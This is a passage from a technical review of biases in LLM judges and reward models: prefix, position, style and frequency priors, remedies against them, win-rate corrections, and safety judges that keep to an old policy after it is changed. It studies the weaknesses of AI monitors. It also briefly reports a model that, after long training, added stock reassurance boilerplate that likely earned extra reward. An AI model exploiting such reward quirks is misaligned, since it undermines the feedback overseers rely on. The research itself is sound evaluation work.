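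In the first row, which has no leak, the less likely word stays at 20% even though the two words are equally good. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) treats this as a bias in its own right, because the reference model's preferences survive even when the reward is correct. It focuses on the extreme case where the reference model prefers one answer by 99 to 1. Such ratios arise easily with long answers because token probabilities multiply. If each of 100 tokens in one answer is 5% more probable than its counterpart in another, the first answer is about 130 times as probable.

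This derivation concerns the full probability of an answer in its context, and a leak of word frequency alone would have a different effect. Suppose "use" and "utilise" are equally likely in a certain kind of report, although "use" is 100 times as common in general. A leak of the full log-probability would leave them at 50% each. A leak of the same strength, but of overall frequency alone, would multiply the odds of "use" by 100^0.5, or 10, and raise its share to 91%. The frequency-only leak would do more to make a model's writing generic. The regressions in the 2025 study can't separate the two kinds of leak, because common words also tend to be likely in context.

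A leak of the full log-probability can only strengthen a bias the reference model already has. So it would not by itself explain results like West and Potts's finding that base models chose random numbers fairly evenly while tuned models strongly favoured 7.

### A preference for familiar text in the data

Zhang, Yu and colleagues attribute α to the people who rate answers, not to the base model. They cite psychological research in which people prefer things they have seen before and find easily processed text more believable. A reward model trained on ratings from people with these preferences would reward predictable text even if it inherited no such preference from its base model. Labels from an AI judge could have a similar effect if the judge favours familiar text.

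*Verbalized Sampling* tested this on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. The paper took 6,874 pairs of answers that had the same prompt and the same correctness rating, and measured how probable each answer was under two large base models. People tended to rate the more probable answer as more helpful, with an estimated α of 0.57 for Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 for GLM 4.5.

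These estimates probably reflect some real differences in quality, since one of two equally correct answers can be clearer, and clear text is often more predictable. They also don't give the size of the double-counting effect, because the researchers measured the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the total for the whole answer. For a 200-token answer, a weight of 0.57 on the average equals a weight of about 0.003 on the total. The effect on training would then depend on β.

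### Prefixes that change the reward

Another experiment points to preference data as the source of a large bias. In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) added short sentences such as "I am a woman." to the beginning of answers. They had trained the reward models on pairs of comments from online forums, using upvotes to decide which comment was better. Each model received both comments together, in both orders, so it worked more like a pairwise judge than most reward models do.

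One reward model, based on Llama 2 7B, learned from a legal advice forum. When it compared two copies of the same answer, it preferred the copy that began "I am a woman." to the copy without a prefix in 98.8% of cases. It preferred the "woman" copy to one that began "I am a man." in 90.5% of cases. The preference also affected comparisons between different answers. The model normally agreed with the forum's upvotes 79% of the time, but this accuracy fell by 18 percentage points when only the worse answer had the "woman" prefix and rose by 9 points when only the better answer had it.

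Word frequency doesn't explain these preferences. On the forum data, "I am hispanic." tended to beat "I am white.", although "hispanic" is a much rarer word. Every prefix also tended to beat having no prefix.

Kumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with seven base models. Before preference training, the models' preferences differed. Flan-T5, for example, strongly favoured "white" over "hispanic", while Falcon-7B did the opposite. After training on the forum data, their preferences were similar. Training on a different dataset, with machine-written answers, produced models that preferred no prefix to either gender prefix. The researchers conclude that the bias came mainly from the preference data.

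This can be reconciled with the finding that values from the base model survive preference training. Forum comments may contain a consistent signal about personal statements, so training on them can replace the base model's leaning. Few preference pairs depend on whether "freedom" is better than "love", so training is less likely to change the base model's leaning there. Whether a frequency-driven prior survives would similarly depend on how often the preference data reward a rare word over a common one.

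The bias was fairly easy to reduce. Kumar and colleagues made three versions of each training pair with randomly chosen prefixes and left the preference unchanged, so a prefix no longer predicted which answer was better. Models trained on these pairs had almost no preference between "man" and "woman", and their normal accuracy barely changed, but they still preferred answers without a prefix. Training with racial prefixes also reduced the effect of gender prefixes, though less than training with gender prefixes did.

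A newer study shows that a prefix's meaning can outweigh its familiarity. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers and compared them with plainly stated wrong ones. The accuracy of five reward models fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points, even though the prefix is a stock phrase and a preference for common wording should have favoured the answers that contained it.

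### Tests on full-length answers

Fein and colleagues also tested whether reward models favour text that a particular language model finds predictable. They used 4,800 full-length answers to real users' prompts, written by 24 language models. For each answer, they measured the log-probability per byte of text under ten language models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They then subtracted the median for the other nine models:

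relative score for model m = score under m − median score under the other nine

A high relative score means that an answer is unusually predictable for that model. The correlations between these scores and the rewards were weak, with an average size of 0.08 to 0.12 depending on the reward model, or about 1% of the variation in how a reward model ranks answers. Some individual correlations were larger, and for all five reward models the highest was with Qwen2.5-7B. The table compares that correlation with the one for each reward model's own base model, except for the fifth reward model, whose base model was not among the ten.

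| Reward model | Base model | Correlation with own base | Correlation with Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | Qwen3 8B | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | Qwen3 0.6B | −0.05 | 0.37 |

None of the reward models correlates most strongly with its own base model, which is evidence against their inheriting a preference for text that is predictable to that base. The two 8B Skywork models help isolate the base model's effect because they share a training process but have different bases. The correlation with Llama 3.1 8B was 0.19 for the Llama-based model and 0.17 for the Qwen-based one, so building on Llama made almost no difference. However, Fein and colleagues cite earlier work in which reward models ranked answers from their own base model's family slightly higher.

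The researchers suggest that the reward models learned to recognise the styles of language models that are common in preference data. But the correlations don't control for quality, so another possible explanation is that Qwen2.5-7B gives relatively high probabilities to better answers. The researchers could not find a simple linear correction for this bias, although the same approach worked for length and expressions of uncertainty.

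The test is not informative about word frequency, because common wording makes an answer more predictable for all ten language models, and subtracting the median removes most of what they share. Using the unadjusted log-probabilities would keep the effect of common words but mix it with the effects of context and quality.

The earlier test of common and rare wording could show whether a reward model's preference for common wording comes from its base model or its preference data. The test would need to use full-length answers and compare reward models built from different base models but trained on the same preference data. If the preference comes from the base model, it should be larger in reward models whose base model assigns the common wording a higher probability relative to the rare wording. If it comes from the preference data, it should be about the same in all the reward models and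 change when the data change.

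## Which general corrections make judges more reliable?

CalibraEval corrects for order, PopDebias for famous names and the random-number method for favourite scores. A developer often doesn't know which of these priors a judge has, so a remedy that works against several would be more useful. Candidates include changes to the prompt, panels of judges and corrections based on human ratings.

Swapping the order of the answers is the most common remedy, but it only removes a preference for a slot or a letter. A preference for a familiar name or phrasing remains because it follows the answer to its new position. Suppose x and y are equally good, and the judge adds 0.8 to the log-odds of whichever comes first and 0.5 to the log-odds of x because its phrasing is familiar. The log-odds for x are then 1.3 when x comes first and −0.3 when it comes second. Averaging the two removes the 0.8 but leaves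 the 0.5, so the judge still gives x a 62% probability of being the better answer.

Xu and colleagues tested corrections on judges that favour elaborate answers. They built sets of 30 answers from true and false statements, some with added clauses that sounded authoritative but gave no information. They then used the judges' comparisons to look for the five best answers in each set. Counting wins identified 61% of the best answers, as did voting across both presentation orders. Adjusting the results for length raised this to 85%.

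### Remedies compared on five judges

*Judging the Judges* compared nine remedies on five judges. It first measured the judges' biases on pairs of answers that deserved a tie. The test for position bias used identical answers, and the test for style bias used the same content in markdown (headings, bullet points and bold text) and in plain prose. The bias score is the share of verdicts for one answer minus the share for the other, so 0 means no preference.

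Position bias was at most 0.04 for every judge, while style bias ranged from 0.10 for GPT-4o to 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two people who compared 30 of the style pairs chose markdown 57% of the time on average, but every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The judges' preference therefore seems much stronger than any gain in readability would justify, although two people are a small sample. Markdown may be familiar to judges because chatbots write so much of it, but the study didn't measure how predictable each version was.

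The next table shows how much three of the remedies changed accuracy, in percentage points. Accuracy means agreement with human verdicts on 400 pairs from MT-Bench, and with the known better answer on about 200 adversarial pairs from LLMBar. In the combined remedy, the judge reasons step by step and scores the answers on five criteria, seeing them in both orders. Under both swapping and the combined remedy, a pair counts as a tie if the verdict changes with the order.

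| Judge | MT-Bench: swap | MT-Bench: reasoning | MT-Bench: combined | LLMBar: swap | LLMBar: reasoning | LLMBar: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.7 | +0.2 | −0.5 | −7.5 | 0.0 | −7.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.8 | +7.2 | +11.5 | −4.0 | +13.0 | +4.0 |
| GPT-4o | +1.5 | +0.4 | +0.7 | −11.1 | +3.0 | −8.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +3.0 | +1.0 | +4.5 | −6.5 | +4.0 | −13.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +4.7 | +2.0 | +7.5 | −1.5 | +3.0 | +1.0 |

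On MT-Bench, the remedies helped some judges a lot and others hardly at all. Only Claude's two large gains and Flash's 7.5-point gain remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Flash with the combined remedy reached 71.0%, the highest score in the study, at about a fifteenth of the cost of Claude with the same remedy.

Swapping lowered accuracy on LLMBar for all five judges, but largely because of how the benchmark is scored. Every LLMBar pair has a better answer, so a tie always counts as wrong. When the two orders give opposite winners, swapping records a tie, whereas a single call would have been right about half the time. If the verdicts conflict on 20% of pairs, measured accuracy falls by about 10 points, although the judge is no worse at recognising good answers. A developer who needs a winner could average the log-odds from both orders or send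 the tied pairs to a stronger judge. In MT-Bench, people sometimes called a tie, so the extra ties could be correct, which probably explains part of the gain there.

### Why a small average effect can hide many reversals

Order can affect many verdicts even when position bias is only 0.04. With swapping, Claude Sonnet 4 produced ties on 32.8% of MT-Bench pairs. Some of these may have been ties in both orders, but many probably came from conflicting verdicts, since the combined remedy uses the same rule and produced ties on only 12.5%.

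Opposite position biases can cancel in the average. Suppose a judge sees each pair in both orders and picks whichever answer comes first both times on 14% of pairs, and whichever comes second both times on 12%. Swapping the order changes its winner on 26% of pairs, but its average lean toward the first position is only 2 points. GPT-OSS-120b came close to this in tests by Zarei and colleagues when the summaries came before the article.

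The direction of position bias can also vary from question to question. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1-mini had no significant lean overall but showed significant position effects on 24 of the 29 questions. Random variation causes further reversals. One judge in *Pinned and Still Unstable* changed nearly 3% of its verdicts when given the same prompt again, even at settings meant to remove randomness.

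A judge can show almost no position bias on two identical answers, because they are an obvious tie, and still rely on position when two different answers are hard to separate. A tester should therefore measure how often swapping the order of a real pair reverses the verdict, as well as the judge's average lean toward one position.

More accurate judges reverse fewer verdicts. Across eight judges in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), the correlation between accuracy on LLMBar and the reversal rate was −0.957. MiniMax-M2.7, one of the stronger judges, still changed 14.7% of its verdicts.

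### Does reasoning before the verdict help?

Reasoning was the safest single change in *Judging the Judges* because it didn't lower any judge's accuracy on either test set. It also reduced style bias, from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* found a larger gain in accuracy for small models. Thinking mode raised the accuracy of Qwen3 4B by 10.5 percentage points and used 1.8 times as much computation. Putting seven worked examples in the prompt added only 4.5 points and used about eight times as much computation. Thinking also raised the judge's consistency from 91.2% to 93.2% when the prompt attributed an answer to ChatGPT, Qwen3 or a human expert.

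Safety questions were an exception. A judge with a detailed rubric but no thinking scored 95.3% on them, compared with 87.7% for a judge with thinking but no rubric. The rubric explained what a proper refusal looks like and how to treat unnecessary ones, and a judge can't work out a developer's policy on this just by reasoning for longer.

Reasoning doesn't reliably remove bias. In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026), the overall susceptibility rate across twelve biases was 11.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and 12.3% for o4-mini, both reasoning models, and 10.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These models differ in many other ways. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compared models within the same families and found that reasoning models resist bias better on factual questions but remain susceptible to it.

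A judge's written reasoning may also leave out what influenced its verdict. *The Silent Judge* (2025) labelled responses as dating from 2025 or 1950. Swapping the labels shifted GPT-4o's verdicts on creative writing by 16 percentage points in favour of the response labelled 2025. The paper describes this as a shortcut that the judge does not acknowledge, so reading a judge's explanation is a poor way to check for priors.

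### Warnings and self-review

A developer can also warn the judge about a bias before it gives a verdict, or ask it to review the verdict afterwards. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, tested both on seven biases. In the review, the judge analyses whether the bias affected its verdict and then decides again. The table shows average scores over the seven tests, followed by scores on the test with fabricated citations. Six of the tests measure accuracy, and the one for position bias measures consistency across both answer orders.

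| Judge | All tests: no remedy | All tests: warning | All tests: self-review | Citations: no remedy | Citations: warning | Citations: self-review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.2% | 93.5% | 94.3% | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 86.9% | 89.5% | 90.3% | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 80.6% | 85.8% | 87.9% | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% |

Self-review raised the score in 20 of the 21 combinations of judge and bias. The exception was GPT-OSS-120b on position bias, where consistency fell from 80.0% to 78.2%. Warnings lowered the score in seven combinations, never by more than two points, but worked best against fabricated citations. Claude initially got 106 of the 500 citation questions wrong. A warning corrected 62 of these errors, and self-review only 28. In a typical failure of self-review, Claude noted that the citation was fabricated and the claim false,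 but still concluded that its verdict was unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question.

The citation result may overstate the value of a warning. The researchers added citations only to wrong answers, so a judge that rejected every answer with a citation would score 100%. The tests of confident phrasing and professional formatting have the same design. A fairer test would also add these features to correct answers, to show whether the warning makes the judge reject them too.

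Self-review works less well when the developer doesn't know which bias to name. In Yin and colleagues' results for Claude, a general request to look for "any systematic bias" raised the average score by 1.8 points, while naming the bias raised it by 3.1, although they call the general request nearly as effective. None of the seven tests involved common wording or well-known names, so it is unclear whether either method works against a frequency-driven prior.

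Another model can do the reviewing instead. Yin and colleagues tested a reviewer that other researchers had trained on four of the biases. It made all three judges less consistent across orders, even though position bias was one of the four. In *Chain-of-Models* (2026), review within the same model family raised Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy from 66.5% to 74.0% on questions with misleading appeals to authority. Review by GPT-4o, from a different family, did better on three of the four biases tested. This makes sense if models from the same family share more of their priors.

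### Panels of judges

A panel of judges helps only if the judges make different mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how far their mistakes overlap. If n judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, the effective number of independent judges is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Their main panel had ten judges, built from five open models with two prompts each, and ρ was 0.206. The panel was therefore equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206), or about 3.5, independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges were equivalent to between 2.0 and 2.4 independent ones.

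Stronger judges can share more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each agreed with 91% to 93% of the reference verdicts on RewardBench, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so together they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. A mixed panel of six frontier and five open models was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its majority vote was less accurate (91.5%, compared with 93.3% for the three strong judges).

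Ignoring the errors that votes share makes results look more certain than they are. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 100 pairs and tested whether one set of answers was better than another. In up to 28% of samples, the difference was significant when they treated every vote as independent, but not when they allowed for shared errors.

Some methods train judges to agree. *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the Elo rating system from chess, in which a win raises the winner's rating and lowers the loser's, by more if the result was unexpected. A small neural network adjusts the size of each update using features such as how closely each answer resembles the judge's own. It is trained to move each judge's ratings toward the average of all the judges' ratings. On 100 new prompts, the average correlation with human ratings rose from 0.65 to 0.81. Judges had rated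 their own answers between 21% lower and 56% higher than the other judges did, and this range narrowed to between 15% lower and 4% higher.

Consensus can't remove a prior that all the judges share. Suppose three judges overrate answers written in stock phrases by 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. Moving all three to the average removes their disagreement but leaves each judge with a bias of 0.4. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may reinforce a majority's bias. Judges probably share many frequency-driven priors, because developers train models on much of the same public text. A panel is better suited to correcting biases that differ between judges, such as each judge's preference for its own answers.

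### What a judge's comparisons cannot reveal

Xu and colleagues proved that comparisons alone can reveal a judge's preference for a slot but can't separate a preference for a fixed feature, such as familiar wording, from quality. A correction that uses no human labels therefore has to make an assumption. It usually assumes that the feature is unrelated to quality, and so treats any rise in apparent quality with the feature as bias. In their simulations, the correction began to do harm once the correlation between the feature and quality exceeded a threshold between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the set-up. The assumption is doubtful for common wording, which is often clearer.

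A small number of trusted labels can show whether to use a correction. Xu and colleagues propose turning it on only if the corrected judge agrees with the labels at least as well as the uncorrected judge does. They tested this rule on a length correction with repeated samples of labels. With ten or more labels, the rule never turned on a harmful correction in 6,000 decisions, although the true error rate could still be as high as 6%. But even with 40 labels, it turned on the correction in only 59% of the cases where the correction would have helped.

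The correction helped cheap judges most. For five of them, the share of the best answers they found rose by 20 to 32 percentage points. Most of the stronger judges already found all the best answers, so they had no room to improve. For Claude Haiku 4.5, which slightly preferred brief answers, the share fell from 93% to 87%.

### Correcting verdicts with human labels

With enough human labels, a developer can correct the judge's confidence directly. A judge is calibrated if, when it gives the first answer a 70% chance of being better, people prefer that answer 70% of the time. But a judge can be calibrated overall and still be biased. In this made-up example, the judge's confidence is 70% for every pair, and half the pairs fall in each row.

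| Pairs | Judge's confidence in the first answer | How often people prefer it |
|---|---|---|
| First answer is longer | 70% | 58% |
| First answer is shorter | 70% | 82% |
| All pairs | 70% | 70% |

A judge can be right on average but still overrate long answers and underrate short ones. Multicalibration requires the judge's confidence to be accurate within many groups at once. Let f be the judge's confidence in the first answer, and let Y be 1 if people prefer that answer and 0 otherwise. For every group and every range of confidence, the average of Y − f should be close to zero.

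*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) applies this to judges with a method called CaLLM. It converts both answers into lists of numbers that represent their content and style, takes the difference, and adds the judge's confidence. An algorithm then searches human-labelled pairs for groups where the confidence is wrong and corrects the confidence for those groups. The developer doesn't have to name the groups in advance.

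Across five datasets, CaLLM reduced the median error by about 64% for position, 60% for length and 46% for model family. Accuracy rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points. The method needs many labels, though. The remaining position error was 2.8% on a dataset with 73,900 comparisons, but 13.4% on MT-Bench, which had only 709. Naming a group also helps, since the length error fell by roughly another third when the researchers told the algorithm which answer was longer.

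To correct a frequency-driven prior, a developer could define groups by which answer has the lower perplexity or the more common name. No one has tested this yet. The correction would move the judge towards human ratings, so any preference the raters have for familiar text would remain.

*DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) needs fewer human labels because it uses them to adjust a ranking rather than individual verdicts. It first separates each judge's slot preference from its preferences between answers, using the same sum of log-odds as the swap calculation. This works better than averaging the judge's probabilities across the two orders. If an answer leads by 1 in log-odds and the slot preference is 3, the judge picks that answer 98% of the time in one order and 12% in the other. The average is 55%, but without the slot preference the judge would pick it 73% of the time.

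DIAL then looks for one ranking that the judges share and a few directions in which they disagree. It assumes that the human ranking is roughly a mixture of these patterns and uses human comparisons to find the mixture. Ranking 20 chatbots from human votes alone requires a developer to estimate 19 differences, but with one shared ranking and two directions of disagreement, the developer estimates only three numbers. In theory, with 100 human comparisons, this lowers the expected error due to limited data from about 0.095 to 0.015 in log loss. The approach is worthwhile if the assumption about the patterns adds less than 0.08 to the log loss. That added error does not shrink as human data accumulates, so the method can gradually rely more on the human votes.

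Cai and colleagues report that DIAL, using few labels and more than 410,000 verdicts from 21 judges, produced rankings close to people's. But a prior that all the judges share becomes part of the shared ranking. Changing the mixture can't separate that prior from quality, so only the direct weight on human votes can correct it.

For single scores, the simplest method is to fit a line from the judge's scores to human ones. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (Morandi, 2026) compared this with a flexible neural network. Both removed nearly all of a judge's average leniency of 0.71 points with 100 labelled examples. The network needed more data to outperform the line, and with 1,500 examples its average error was 0.32 points, against 0.36 for the line. The judge was simulated, and the reference scores came from GPT-4 rather than people. Neither method can remove a preference for a name or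 a phrase, because two answers with the same original score always get the same corrected score.

The table below shows which priors each remedy can address. Few studies have tested names or wording directly, so some entries are inferred from how the method works.

| Remedy | Slot or letter | Favourite score | Familiar name | Familiar wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping the order | Yes, if the effect is constant | Not relevant | No | No |
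| Hiding authors' names | No | No | Yes, unless the name is part of the answer | No |
| Reasoning first | Usually helps | Unclear | Small gain in one study | Untested |
| Warning or self-review | Mixed results | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Panel of judges | Only what the judges don't share | Only what they don't share | Only what they don't share | Only what they don't share |
| Fitting scores to human ratings | No | Corrects the average but can't break ties | No | No |
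| Multicalibration | Yes | Designed for pairs only | Yes, with enough suitable labels | Yes, unless the human raters share the preference |
| DIAL | Yes | Designed for pairs only | Partly | Partly |

### Correcting a win rate

Developers often need to know only how frequently one model beats another, not which individual verdicts are wrong. A modest sample of human labels can then correct the estimated win rate for errors from any source, including a prior that nobody has identified.

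Suppose a judge compares a new model with an old one on 1,000 prompts and prefers the new model 66% of the time. People then label another 200 comparisons of the same kind. They prefer the new model in 100 of them, and the judge agrees on 90 of these. They prefer the old model in the other 100, and the judge agrees on only 60. The judge's sensitivity is 0.90 and its specificity is 0.60. The Rogan–Gladen formula, which epidemiologists use to correct for errors in medical tests, gives

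true win rate = (judge's win rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

= (0.66 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.52

So the apparent lead almost disappears, and the uncertainty grows. A 95% interval for the judge's own figure runs from about 63% to 69%, which looks like a clear win, but the corrected interval runs from about 39% to 65%.

A method called PPI++ starts from the human result and uses the judge only for a small adjustment:

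human win rate + λ × (judge's rate on all the prompts − judge's rate on the labelled sample)

The weight λ depends on how closely the judge's verdicts track human verdicts, and is about 0.55 here. The judge preferred the new model in 130 of the 200 labelled comparisons, or 65%. The estimate is therefore 0.50 + 0.55 × (0.66 − 0.65), or about 51%, with a narrower interval of roughly 44% to 57%. Neither method changes individual verdicts, so they can't correct preference data or rewards.

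The denominator in the Rogan–Gladen formula, Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Dividing by a small J magnifies every error. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that this magnification becomes dangerous when a developer measures the judge's error rates on one model's answers and applies them to another's.

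A preference for familiar phrasing can cause this problem. Suppose models P and Q both answer 60% of questions correctly, and the judge passes 90% of the correct answers from each. It also passes 40% of P's wrong answers, because P writes in familiar phrases, but only 20% of Q's. The judge therefore passes 70% of P's answers and 62% of Q's. Correcting both pass rates with Q's error rates gives the right figure for Q, 60%, but 71% for P, which widens P's false lead from 8 points to 11.

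In Fiedler's experiment, a shared calibration ranked two models in the wrong order, by a wider margin than the raw verdicts did. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B on a set of biology questions. With Mistral Large as the judge, the raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and the shared correction put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. The judge was much worse at grading Gemma, with a J of 0.09 compared with 0.38 for Qwen. Using the same formula with error rates measured separately for each model gave an interval more than 100 points wide. PPI++ put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8.

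Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, and not sharing a calibration between models whose J clearly differs. A shared calibration can be wrong even when the models pass this check. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and the difference in J was small enough to be chance, but the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

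## What do these priors do to safety oversight?

Many developers train models on a judge's verdicts, so a small prior in the judge can change how the trained model behaves. Others use judges to enforce a safety policy, and a prior can override that policy.

### From verdict probabilities to training labels

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) was an early example of training on AI labels. For each of 182,831 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, a model wrote two responses. The researchers gave a second model both responses, marked (A) and (B), and a principle such as choosing the less harmful one. They took the probabilities it assigned to the two options, rescaled them to add up to 1, and trained a reward model to reproduce them rather than a single winner. People supplied the labels for helpfulness.

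Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) did much the same at Google in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, using the verdict tokens "1" and "2". RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People who compared summaries from models trained each way preferred them equally often, so AI labels can work well despite a judge's priors.

Those priors were large enough that when Lee and colleagues swapped the two summaries, the largest of their three judges chose the same position both times in 18% of pairs, and the smallest in 56%. In these cases the largest judge nearly always chose the first summary, and the two smaller ones nearly always chose the second. Digit frequency can't explain this difference, because 1 is more common than 2 and should have favoured the first summary in all three. The researchers averaged the probabilities from both orders before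 training.

Developers still use judges this way. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models, describes preference data labeled partly by a judge and reinforcement learning in which a judge gave some of the rewards. The judge tended to prefer longer responses, so the developers controlled for length. For their reasoning model, they built 200,000 preference pairs without a judge by treating a large model's response as better than a much smaller model's. This keeps a judge's priors out of the labels, but the trained model may also pick up incidental differences in style between the two models.

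Language-model judges haven't fully replaced human raters. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that academic studies find human and AI preference data comparable, yet leading laboratories still regard human data as a competitive advantage.

### How a small bias becomes a training signal

If two answers are equally good and the judge has a bias of 0.4 in log-odds towards one of them, it gives that answer a probability of σ(0.4), or about 60%. The effect on training depends on what the bias correlates with and how the developer records the label.

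| Label | Bias towards the first slot, random order | Bias towards common wording |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities from one order | 60/40 or 40/60, equally often | 60/40 every time |
| Probabilities averaged over both orders | 50/50 | 60/40 every time |
| Likelier verdict only | Each answer wins half the time | The common wording always wins |

When the answers are in random order, a slot bias adds noise to the labels but doesn't favour any kind of answer. That changes if the order isn't random, for example if the newer model's answer always comes first.

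A bias towards common wording pushes in the same direction in every pair, so a reward model learns it more reliably as more pairs are collected. A reward model that reproduces the 60/40 labels gives the common wording an extra reward of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. At the theoretical optimum, training with this reward multiplies the odds of the common wording by e^(0.4/β). If β is 0.1, the factor is about 55, so two wordings that started out equally likely end up at 98% and 2%. Training usually stops well short of this optimum, but the direction is the same. If the base model's own probabilities also influenced the reward, they would add to the effect.

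*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) similarly models human labeling errors as random noise with a mean of zero, and an AI judge's errors as a fixed function of the input that doesn't average out with more data. This understates human bias, because human raters seem to share a preference for familiar text.

*Constitutional AI* found that probabilities made much better labels than verdicts alone when the judge answered immediately. When the judge reasoned first, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0% or 100%, so the researchers limited them to between 40% and 60%. This stopped the trained model from giving extreme responses, but a clear win and a tie broken by a small prior could then both be labeled 60/40.

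*Constitutional AI* also reports that a model trained for too long began adding boilerplate to most of its answers to harmful prompts, telling users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". This would be expected if such phrases earned a slightly higher reward. The experiment doesn't show whether they earned it by being warm or by being familiar.

### Thirteen judges and a changed policy

A safety judge should apply whatever policy its developer supplies. *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini et al., 2026) tested this on 13 judges, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three models trained for safety classification. The judges read users' requests and answered "YES-UNSAFE" or "NO-SAFE" without explanation. The policy covered five subjects, including self-harm and misinformation, and generally treated neutral information about them as safe.

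The main test set had 779 requests in French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean, which human annotators had labelled by subject and severity. With these labels, the researchers could change the policy and work out the new correct verdicts. Under one variant, every mention of self-harm counted as safe and every mention of sexual content counted as unsafe. Under a stricter variant, any mention of the five subjects counted as unsafe, including a request for resources on self-harm.

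On average, the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts when more than 15% should have changed. So at least 10% of verdicts were wrong under the new policy because the judge had kept to the old one. If a developer trained on those verdicts, the errors would concentrate on the subjects where the policy had changed, so they would not average out. Removing the policy from the prompt barely affected accuracy under the original policy, which suggests that the judges had been relying on a similar boundary learned in training.

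The researchers then presented the same task as ordinary classification. They renamed the classes 1 and 2, kept the definitions and removed every mention of safety. The share of verdicts that changed with the policy more than doubled. The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on safe items and the accuracy on unsafe items. Guessing scores 50%.

| Policy | Requests: safety task | Requests: classes 1 and 2 | With replies: safety task | With replies: classes 1 and 2 |
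|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.2% | 68.1% | 72.6% | 70.8% |
| Self-harm safe, sexual content unsafe | 57.5% | 68.1% | 68.9% | 69.3% |
| Any mention unsafe | 54.1% | 55.9% | 68.4% | 49.4% |

Changing more verdicts didn't always improve accuracy. With the stricter policy and the replies included, accuracy fell to chance. Across all the test sets, renaming the classes raised accuracy in eight of ten comparisons under the changed policies.

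These judges are no longer the strongest available, and they had to answer without giving an explanation. A newer judge that reasons through the policy before answering might follow it more closely.

### Why this points to meaning more than frequency

Adding the log-odds from the prior and the evidence can explain the effect of renaming the classes. Suppose a judge's safety training gives a neutral question about self-harm log-odds of 3 in favour of SAFE, and the stricter policy adds 2 in favour of UNSAFE. The total is still 1 in favour of SAFE, which is a probability of 73%. If calling the classes 1 and 2 removes the prior, the same policy gives the unsafe class a probability of 88%.

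A control experiment makes it unlikely that the leaning comes from how common the word "SAFE" is. The researchers gave the judges the same two verdicts but an absurd policy under which only ball sports were unsafe. Most judges were more than 95% accurate on texts about sports and school subjects. When the requests were dangerous but didn't mention sport, so that "NO-SAFE" was always correct, the Claude models and Tiny Aya, a small model from Cohere, got 15% to 45% wrong. The policy and the verdict words were the same in both tests, so the dangerous content must have caused these errors.

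The renaming experiment alone is less conclusive because it changed the verdict words, the mention of safety and the policy's layout at once. The digits 1 and 2 also differ in frequency, so using them doesn't remove every token preference.

### What the frequency result shows

Alloula and colleagues also found an effect of word frequency, but in the requests rather than the verdicts. They gave the judges a short explanation of an unfamiliar term or event in each request and counted how often the verdict changed. Judges changed their verdicts less often on requests made up of common words. They changed about twice as many verdicts on a set of 194 English requests containing slang or events from after July 2024 as on the multilingual set. On the English requests, the explanations raised the judges' average F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, by 0.06.

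Frequency here seems to affect how easily a judge's verdict changes, not which verdict the judge tends to give. A good judge should also show much of this pattern, because explaining a word it can already interpret adds nothing, while explaining new slang can reveal that a harmless-looking request is dangerous.

The measure of frequency is rough. For each language, the researchers counted words in a sample of 10 billion tokens of web text, ignored the 200 most common words and scored each request by its rarest remaining word. This has several weaknesses:

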